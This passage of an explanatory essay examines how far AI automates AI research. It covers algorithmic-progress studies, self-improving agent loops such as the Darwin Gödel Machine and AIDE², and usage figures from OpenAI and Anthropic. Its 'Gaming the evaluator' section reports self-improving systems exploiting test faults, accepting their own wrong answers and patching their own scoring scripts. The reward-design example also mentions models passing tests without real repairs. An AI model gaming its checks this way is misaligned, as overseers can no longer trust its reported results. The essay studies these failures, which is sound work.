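Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. Their broad abilities come from one general architecture, as believers in powerful general methods might have hoped, but that architecture first had to learn from a vast amount of accumulated human knowledge.

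Drawing on its own experience, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. It names the transformer and mixture-of-experts models (in which only some parts of the network work on each token) as exceptions, and says that such ideas arrive years apart. In between, developers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says Claude now does this kind of work well, so it expects AI to speed up research even if Claude never acquires good research judgement.

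This is first-hand evidence of how a leading developer spends its time, although the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It describes research within one approach, and an approach can progress steadily for years while a better one goes unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that if progress stalls, overcoming the obstacle may require a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the transformer.

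### Where past gains came from

A more direct way to compare the two views is to measure how much individual innovations contributed to past progress. Researchers have estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000. That estimate combines all algorithmic progress into a single quantity that grows with time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to find out which changes produced the gain.

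They began by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, predicted a total of 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. Even with generous estimates from other papers for better data and other improvements, the total gain at this small scale stayed under 100 times, far short of 22,000.

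The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that the advantage of one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, grew with scale. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, while transformers process many tokens together. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

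The reason is that the two architectures improve at different rates. Suppose that prediction error, above some minimum that no model can beat, falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the old architecture and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute. The new architecture can then match the old one with less compute, by a factor proportional to C^(1−α/β). This factor is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with C if β is larger than α.

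A second change also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 an influential paper advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger networks. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, named after its model, showed that they should increase network size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these results to the compute budgets of 2023 and got the breakdown below. Because the gains multiply, the table also expresses them as doublings, which can be added.

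| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Doublings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the progress the study could explain. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that add up. They cite earlier work for this, but Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to separate the contributions.

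The experiments have serious weaknesses, however. The largest LSTM had about 20 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objects that the results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The advantage of transformers might grow more slowly at untested scales. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two large changes keep a majority share when they vary the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. They also concede that few people have looked for the best settings for large LSTMs, and that better ones could narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning and reasoning.

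The growing advantage of the transformer also makes "algorithmic progress" hard to measure. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines developers who switched to transformers in 2018, invented nothing afterwards, and trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as the models got larger, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though the algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the growth rate on that measure is zero.

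### The part played by data

Progress also comes from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data explains most of the gains that people credit to algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on different pairings of a year's publicly known training recipe with a public text collection from the same or another year. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12, and better model recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7.

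The two studies cover different periods, so this result need not contradict the transformer's 72% share. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in the other study. They also score models on benchmark questions, where well-chosen training text helps, while Gundlach and colleagues measure prediction error on a fixed kind of text. Together, the results suggest that one very large change in architecture was followed by a period in which most measurable pretraining gains came from data.

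The work on data was mostly incremental. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on the whole web, with better tools for extracting text and trained classifiers to pick out the useful pages. Researchers can test such changes by training small models and comparing scores, so this kind of progress seems well suited to automation. But Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also note that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of web pages.

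Epoch AI thinks that both data and scale-dependent changes played an important role, and that neither fully explains the estimates. Its best guess for total software progress, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. That total is too uncertain to divide precisely among its causes. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a transformer advantage that grows with scale.

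### How large and small steps fit together

Anthropic's account and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues can both be true. Anthropic describes how often big ideas arrive and what researchers do the rest of the time, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute each change saves. A field can spend nearly all its time on small improvements and still get most of its efficiency gains from one idea. They do disagree about what counts as a big idea. Anthropic includes mixture-of-experts in its short list of exceptions, but Gundlach and colleagues credit it with only a twofold gain.

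Large advances also need small steps to reach their full effect. The transformer's advantage grew to its full size only because developers kept training larger models, which tend to fail in new ways. Training becomes unstable, memory runs out, or chips sit idle too long waiting for data. Patel and Han suggest that the main value of model research since 2019 was to remove such obstacles so that developers could use more compute. A fix that lets a large training run finish may save hardly any compute in a small experiment, so it will barely register in a study of efficiency.

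Ordinary progress sometimes builds up until it makes a breakthrough possible. Millidge makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. The method started to work well on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to succeed some of the time.

Large steps can also be hard to recognise. An innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some would even look harmful. A researcher, human or AI, who keeps only the changes that help small models could discard the most valuable one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a more recent example, the V3 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V3 was trained in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful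 chips. The innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's scenario, which needs large gains on hardware that the AI already has or can quickly rent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then produce a leap in algorithms but have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit. But the pattern comes from one family of methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress, and says it can support an argument for or against a software-driven explosion.

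Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same history. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten between 2018 and early 2026. To him, this suggests that once researchers have the right basic method, they soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. A new method might then reach its full power quickly, without a long series of improvements. He does not consider the analogy strong evidence. His estimate also excludes better data, longer inputs and post-training, which took large teams years of work.

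### What evidence would favour each side

Byrnes's view would gain strong support if a system outside the language-model family, trained on a small fraction of the compute used for the best language models, did intellectual work that they could not. It would gain more if a small team then took that system well beyond human level in a few dozen person-years. Since he expects the method to look unimpressive until shortly before then, the lack of any sign of it today counts only slightly against him. A premise that is easier to test is his prediction that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If they did, a simple core of intelligence might still exist, but AI would not need it to reach the abilities he has in mind.

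Strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be an AI that kept improving itself on fixed hardware, without help from its programmers, and found each round of improvements faster than the last. Years of slow but steady self-improvement under the same conditions would be evidence against his view, because he expects very few systems to stay between stalling and accelerating. Current progress doesn't test this, because it still depends so much on people and new chips.

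Hanson's position would look stronger if a promising new method needed years of fixes, data and specialised knowledge from many organisations before it overtook the old one. Researchers with enough chips could already test the question by repeating the comparison of LSTMs and transformers with thousands of times more compute, and by removing recent improvements from a large model one at a time. If the transformer's lead stopped growing and no single improvement stood out, the case for many small steps would be much stronger. If the lead kept growing as predicted, the transformer, a single idea from 2017, would account for most of the efficiency gains of the following years.

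## Programs that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that understands and modifies itself. Researchers have since built small working programs that fit part of that description. Each uses a language model to edit code, which in some cases includes the program's own scaffold, but the model's weights usually stay unchanged. These programs are the closest thing to seed AI that anyone can test, and the important question is whether a program that has improved itself is then better at improving itself further.

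### The Gödel machine

The strictest version of the idea came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only if it can first prove formally that the change is beneficial, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it. "Beneficial" has an exact meaning here. Let u be the total reward that the designers want the machine to collect over its lifetime. Before making a rewrite p, the machine must prove that

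E[u | make rewrite p now] > E[u | do not make it],

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the proof also establishes that waiting would not be wiser.

This condition is very hard to meet, because a proof needs axioms. The machine would need a formal description of its code, its hardware and the environment in which it will act. Describing the code and hardware is feasible. Describing the environment might be possible for a board game, but nobody can write axioms for all the requests that users will make of a coding assistant, or for what counts as a good answer to each. Even with a fixed list of tasks, no theory predicts whether rewording an instruction to a language model will make it fix more software faults. The result depends on billions of weights, and the only known way to find out is to run the model.

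Logic also limits the machine, which takes its name from Kurt Gödel. He showed that any consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some helpful rewrites might therefore have no proof, and the machine would have to skip them. AI systems that prove difficult theorems could speed up the search for proofs, but they would not supply the axioms needed to prove those rewrites helpful.

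Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, call such proofs generally impractical and note that later systems run tests instead. Testing makes self-modification feasible but gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee that it will never accept a harmful change if its axioms are right. A harmful change can pass a test because scores depend partly on luck and cover only the tasks in the test.

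### How the modern versions work

Most of the modern systems follow some version of this procedure:

1. People supply a working program, a set of tasks and a way to score the results. The program goes into an archive with its score.
2. The system picks a program from the archive as the parent.
3. A language model reads the parent's code, usually along with the results of earlier attempts, and writes a changed version.
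4. The system runs the new version on the tasks and scores it.
5. If the new version passes the acceptance rule, it becomes available as a parent. Some rules accept only a new best score. Others keep any version that works, since a mediocre program may have excellent descendants.
6. The system returns to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

The procedure resembles the evolving population of programs that Yudkowsky named as a possible trigger for an intelligence explosion. It becomes self-referential only if the program in the archive also writes the changes in step 3.

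The Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia developed the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which keeps an archive of coding agents. A parent agent edits its own code to produce a child. According to *Dalek* (2026), the system picks parents by their performance and by how many descendants they already have. It then tests each child on coding benchmarks, chiefly SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software. The designers reasoned that an agent that gets better at fixing software should also get better at fixing itself.

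AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the procedure to programs with other purposes. A person supplies the starting code, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. One task was to find a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. These multiplications are part of training Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google DeepMind reported that the new rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

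AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the saving helped train successors to the models it uses. But the saving was small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1% reduction in training compute equals about three days of ordinary progress.

AIDE² (2026), from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some existing code, a measurable goal and a fixed budget in dollars, and edits the code until the budget is spent. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. Each rewritten agent a gets a grade,

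g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where T is the number of tasks and each r is the score of the agent's solution on data that it never had access to. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if this grade beats the best so far. Hidden data mattered in practice. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the reigning agent on the scores that agents could see.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve | AIDE² |
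|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The coding agent's own scaffold | Programs for tasks that people choose | The scaffold of a research agent |
| What people keep fixed | The model's weights, the benchmarks and the rule for picking parents | The evaluator and the parts of the code that may change | Both language models, the outer-loop agent, the tasks, the budgets and the acceptance rule |
| Time used | About two weeks for 80 rounds | Days of automated experiments for the Gemini routine | 8 days for 99 proposed rewrites |
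| Result | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which also guided the search | 1% less training time for Gemini | Gains over the starting agent on four benchmarks that played no part in the search |

The four benchmarks make AIDE² the best-tested of the three. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the final agent scored 1,790 and the starting agent 1,536. A research agent that Weco's own staff had developed over two years scored 1,511. On a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the search, the final agent improved the forecasting program's skill by 0.793, compared with 0.262 for the starting agent and 0.404 for the human-built one. This was mostly a gain in reliability, since the final agent found a good solution in all three attempts and the other two found a comparable one at most once. On the other two benchmarks, the final agent was only slightly ahead of the human-built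 agent, and on one of them the difference was well within the margin of error.

The rewrites are ordinary engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. The final agent switches between five styles of solution, and every five steps it reworks its best solution in a different style. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history. This made prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks by the end of a run, and shorter prompts allow more attempts on a fixed budget. Another accepted change penalises suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never altered which solution the agent chose.

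Better scaffolds can still improve results a lot. On ALE-Bench, with a larger budget of $20 a run, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the new scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the old one. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### How much of the progress could be luck

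In the 8-day run, the outer loop accepted seven rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. That looks like steady progress, but a loop that accepts any new record will accept some changes even if none of them helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how many. Suppose that 99 rewrites are all exactly as good as the original and their scores differ only by chance. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted rewrites is

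1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Weco ran the procedure three times, and the loop accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. That makes the number of accepted changes almost worthless as evidence of improvement. The improvements may still be real, because the calculation assumes independent errors, some of Weco's proposals crashed and got no grade, and a loop that finds one excellent change early may accept few others. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because the loop didn't use them to select rewrites, and the gain on ALE-Bench is several times larger than its margin of error.

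### Whether an improved program is a better improver

These results show that a loop can produce a better research agent, but they do not show a recursive gain. Weco's human-built agent proposed every change during the 8-day run, and the agents that AIDE² discovered did none of the rewriting.

To measure a recursive gain, researchers have to take an earlier and a later improver, let each work on the same starting program with the same budget, and compare what they produce. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain, on independent tests, when improver I works on program s with a given budget. There is a recursive gain at s if

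g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier).

An ordinary run can't show whether a new improver is better than the old one, because the improver and the program it works on change together. Suppose two programs have the same score, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the old improver works on the first program and the new improver works on the second, the new one will look eight times as good even though it is no better. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the program it works on is nearing the highest possible score.

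The budgets have to match because more attempts usually lead to better results. They also have to match in comparisons with methods that involve no self-modification. *Dalek* cites experiments in which automatic scaffold rewriting, given the same feedback and computing budget, did not consistently beat letting the original agent use more computation on each task.

Few researchers have run the swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies posted up to mid-October 2026, of which 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Twenty-six of those 90 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 reported some related comparison. Only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. The table also includes AIDE², which ran a similar test without claiming a better improver.

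| System | What the researchers compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| STOP (2024) | An original and a self-improved improver | Better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI (2026) | An original and an updated improver, on copies of one system | The updated improver added 7.2 points, the original 4.9 |
| Sivia | An initial and a learned method for updating an agent's skills | The learned method did better |
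| MASS | A model before and after one round of improvement, as the optimiser | Better when language models judged the results |
| AIDE² (2026) | A discovered agent and Weco's human-built agent, in the outer loop | Final grades of 0.780 and 0.782, inconclusive |

STOP is the simplest of these. Its improver is a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and the researchers then gave it its own code to improve. Performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Self-modification may therefore help only when the model is capable enough.

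MetaRSI gives the clearest positive result, a gain about 1.5 times the original improver's on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly coding and science questions. The MASS result is weaker than it looks, because scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat and one of the two outside judges had also written the practice tasks.

Weco used the agent from step 47 of its long run and gave each of the two outer-loop agents three attempts of 50 steps. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, so the discovered agent may be a faster improver. But the results varied too much between attempts for Srikanth and colleagues to conclude this, and they judged further runs too expensive. The comparison was also demanding because the human-built agent had two years of engineering behind it.

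The Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares the full system with a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same. The full system did better, which suggests that letting the improver change was useful over the whole run. But the two versions soon had different programs to work on, so the result doesn't isolate the skill of the later improver. Other work that Chen and colleagues cite found that a coding agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. That weakens the assumption that agents that are better at software engineering are also better at improving themselves.

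*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wen and colleagues, reached a similar overall judgement. It found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Showing acceleration would require a series of swap tests in which each new improver had a larger advantage than the last, but most positive results so far compare one improver with one successor.

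Tests are scarce partly because they are expensive. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more runs of the full loop on independent tests, the minimum needed to rule out a lucky run. The audit itself is limited to papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it. A language model did the first pass of the classification, and a human check of a random sample found many errors, though a separate reader also classified the comparisons of improvers. Poor evidence for a recursive gain also doesn't show that no gain exists.

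### The five-level scale

In September 2026, 35 researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for self-improving AI in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems do more of it themselves at higher levels. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the scale as running from systems that execute improvements to systems that improve the improvement process itself. That paper also presents a loop that writes and revises reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents. It places the loop at the first three levels and does not claim that the loop reaches the fifth.

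AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini belongs near the bottom of the scale because people chose the target and wrote the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² fit somewhere in the middle. They choose what to change in an agent's code, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine may still rely on a fixed procedure for generating and evaluating changes. STOP and MetaRSI match the top level in form because the improver itself changes, but only for a narrow range of tasks. These placements are approximate and do not come from the Chinese paper.

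*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats the levels as measures of autonomy, separate from the strength of the evidence, so a high level doesn't mean that a system works well. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese researchers distinguish two kinds of recursion. Recursion is structural if a change that the system keeps controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if that change leads to better successors on a comparable budget, under independent assessment. STOP with a weak model is structurally recursive but not effectively so, because each round makes it worse.

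### Gaming the evaluator

These systems rely on tests, whereas the Gödel machine relied on proof, so they can improve only what the test measures. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. Then, or even earlier, the loop may start to select programs that exploit faults in the test.

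Chen and colleagues collected many cases of systems that passed their evaluations without getting better at the task. In one robotics project, the evaluator counted a reach as successful if the robot came within a certain distance of its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. Every change accepted over the project's 123 rounds had passed its tests, but the robot never completed the intended task. In another experiment, a language model was trained to produce answers that it would itself accept. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so adding a second judge does not necessarily solve the problem.

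More often, part of the gain is real. A relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 coding tasks that guided its search. It gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other sets of coding tasks, so the first result overstates its improvement by a factor of three or four.

Self-modification does not always make gaming worse. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up small routines for graphics chips, then checked whether the routines were still fast inside a real training program. The starting agent's routines failed this check in 55% of cases and the final agent's in 32%, although the loop had never selected for honest results. The final agent also patched a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own evaluation. A less benign patch could have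 raised the score without improving anything.

An obvious remedy is to let the evaluator improve along with the agent. The Cambridge researchers and their partners did this in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, and checked each new evaluator against a fixed reference to keep the standard from drifting. But the panel that scored the system's mathematical proofs included its own grader. The system beat a human-engineered rival when that grader's scores were counted, but the two were about equal, at 4.03 and 4.08, when they were excluded.

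*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes as a general law that verification, more than capability, determines where self-improvement is possible. That fits the systems described here, which have done best at coding, contest problems and chip routines, where a program can check the result in minutes or hours. It is much harder to test cheaply and reliably whether a new training method will still work in a model a thousand times larger.

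## The tasks of AI research and how much of the coding and experimenting is automated

Self-modifying programs such as AIDE² do a small part of AI research. A company that trains a frontier model also has to choose among competing ideas, prepare data, keep large clusters of chips running, and decide whether a result from a small model justifies a big training run. If Drexler is right, a self-improving system would have to do all of this. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their own research, and Epoch AI published a list of the tasks involved, which made it easier to judge how close AI is to doing them all.

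### A list of more than sixty tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. The standard tool in the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Its nearest match to a frontier AI researcher is the computer and information research scientist, whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That covers almost the whole job, so it is little help in identifying which parts AI has taken over.

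Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much finer list for AI research alone, with more than 60 tasks in six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each phase has its own inputs and outputs. Run, for example, might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. The three parts of Run are watching training runs and fixing problems as they appear, keeping the chips healthy and busy, and keeping released models available to users.

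The researchers split a task further whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that need research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They then rated how far current AI systems automate each task.

| Rating | What AI contributes |
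|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing text |
| 2 | A real speed-up on parts of the task, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large parts of the work, under close human direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

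The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and Epoch AI calls them "quite subjective". The list also describes how people do research today. AI systems might not need to write memos summarising findings for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways unlike anything on the list.

Anthropic has since described its own work in almost the same terms. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press story *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, gave the main result, which was that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August, up from none in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a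 high-level prompt under human supervision, which matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, doing large parts under close direction, which matches level 3. The two shares total more than 100%, so the 90% presumably includes the work that Claude leads. Claude was not yet working completely autonomously.

A share like 26% depends on how the company weights the tasks. If every task counts equally, watching a training run counts as much as deciding whether to start it. The figure also doesn't measure whether a supervisor approves nearly everything or has to step in every day to keep the project from failing. It is Anthropic's assessment of itself, although Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

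### One improvement from idea to training run

An example shows how the phases fit together. Suppose a team is using reinforcement learning to train a model to repair software. Each task comes with n tests, and the grader gives a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. On hard tasks the model nearly always gets 0, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A researcher suggests giving partial credit.

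In the Decide phase, this idea competes with others for chips and for people's time. Somebody has to judge whether all-or-nothing rewards are holding the model back, since the cause might instead be poor data or a fault in the scaffold.

In the Design phase, the team turns the idea into a plan. They might choose a reward of k/(2n) for passing k of n tests, plus an extra 1/2 for passing all of them. A model would then get 0.45 for passing nine tests out of ten and 1 for a complete repair. Under the more obvious rule, a reward of k/n, a model could get 0.9 on every task by always skipping the hardest test in ten. The team also plans to train models of three sizes under the old and new rules, with equal compute, and compare them on tasks that were not used in training.

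Next, in the Build phase, someone writes the new grader, connects it to the training code, assembles the tasks and writes the final test. Small mistakes matter here. If the grader counts a crashed test as a pass, the model will learn to crash tests.

The Run phase consists of six training runs. During these runs, chips can fail, training can become unstable, or a software update can break something unrelated. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the same work would normally take two to three days.

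Suppose the new rule clearly helps the two smaller models but makes no difference to the largest. In the Analyze phase, the team has to work out why. The benefit may fade with scale, the largest run may have had a fault, or the difference may be luck. The team might also read some of the model's attempts and discover that it is passing tests without repairing anything.

In the Communicate phase, the team reports to the people planning the next large training run, and the process returns to the Decide phase to settle whether that run will use the new rule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents have changed the company's research, similarly describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive process whose goal is to get an improvement into one of the main models.

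The table below rates each phase of the example on Epoch AI's scale. The ratings are rough readings of what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own work. They do not come from Epoch AI, which rates single tasks, and tasks within a phase can differ a lot.

| Phase | Task in the example | Rough rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose whether partial credit deserves chips | 1–2 | At OpenAI, people set priorities and planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
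| Design | Write the reward rule and plan the comparison | 2–3 | At Anthropic, Claude can often find a method once people supply the goal |
| Build | Write the grader and the final test | 3–4 | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and engineers direct and review it |
| Run | Watch six runs and repair crashes | 3–4 | Agents at both companies troubleshoot training jobs |
| Analyze | Find out why the largest model gained nothing | 2–3 | Agents investigate, but people decide which results to trust |
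| Communicate | Report to the planners of the large run | Unclear | Neither company gives much detail |

### How much researchers use agents, and for what

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

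That ratio counts the agents' running time rather than their results, so it does not mean the research staff has in effect quadrupled. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious fault in a training run. An agent may also finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day, in which case running time understates its contribution. On the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure. Spending is no better a measure of results, because a less efficient agent costs more for the same work.

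OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to classify the text its agents produced. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text.

Text volume is a crude measure of planning, though. An instruction to stop one project and start another may take two lines, while the resulting code takes thousands. Even if agents made half of the important decisions, planning might be a small share of their output. The stronger evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

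Evidence outside the usage logs also suggests that OpenAI researchers are getting technical help from agents instead of colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it is hard to explain by people generating more text for its own sake, because researchers with broken experiments want them to work.

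Researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but also with a large increase in its supply of compute. More compute would allow more experiments even without the agents.

Huamani reports about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic as of August. A count of agents is even harder to interpret than running time, because it leaves out how long each one worked and on what.

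### Code

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to take over coding first, and thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI's summary of the interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, reports that forming a hypothesis was quick and implementing it was slow. Six of the eight participants predicted that an AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time on its own would automate a substantial fraction of researchers' working hours.

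Much of the coding has since moved to AI. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that are never merged.

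The 80% figure is conservative in some respects, because Anthropic's system for tracing authorship misses some of Claude's code and the other 20% includes code that ordinary programs generated automatically. But the share of lines doesn't show who decided what the code should do, how much of it mattered, or how long people spent checking it. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

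In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because the figure is based on lines of code, regardless of quality.

The two figures seem hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did then. Missed attribution and automatically generated code probably explain much of the remainder, although the figures also differ slightly in scope, since one describes a typical engineer and the other the whole company.

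Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they did not save the company four years. They may also have done little to speed up development of the next model.

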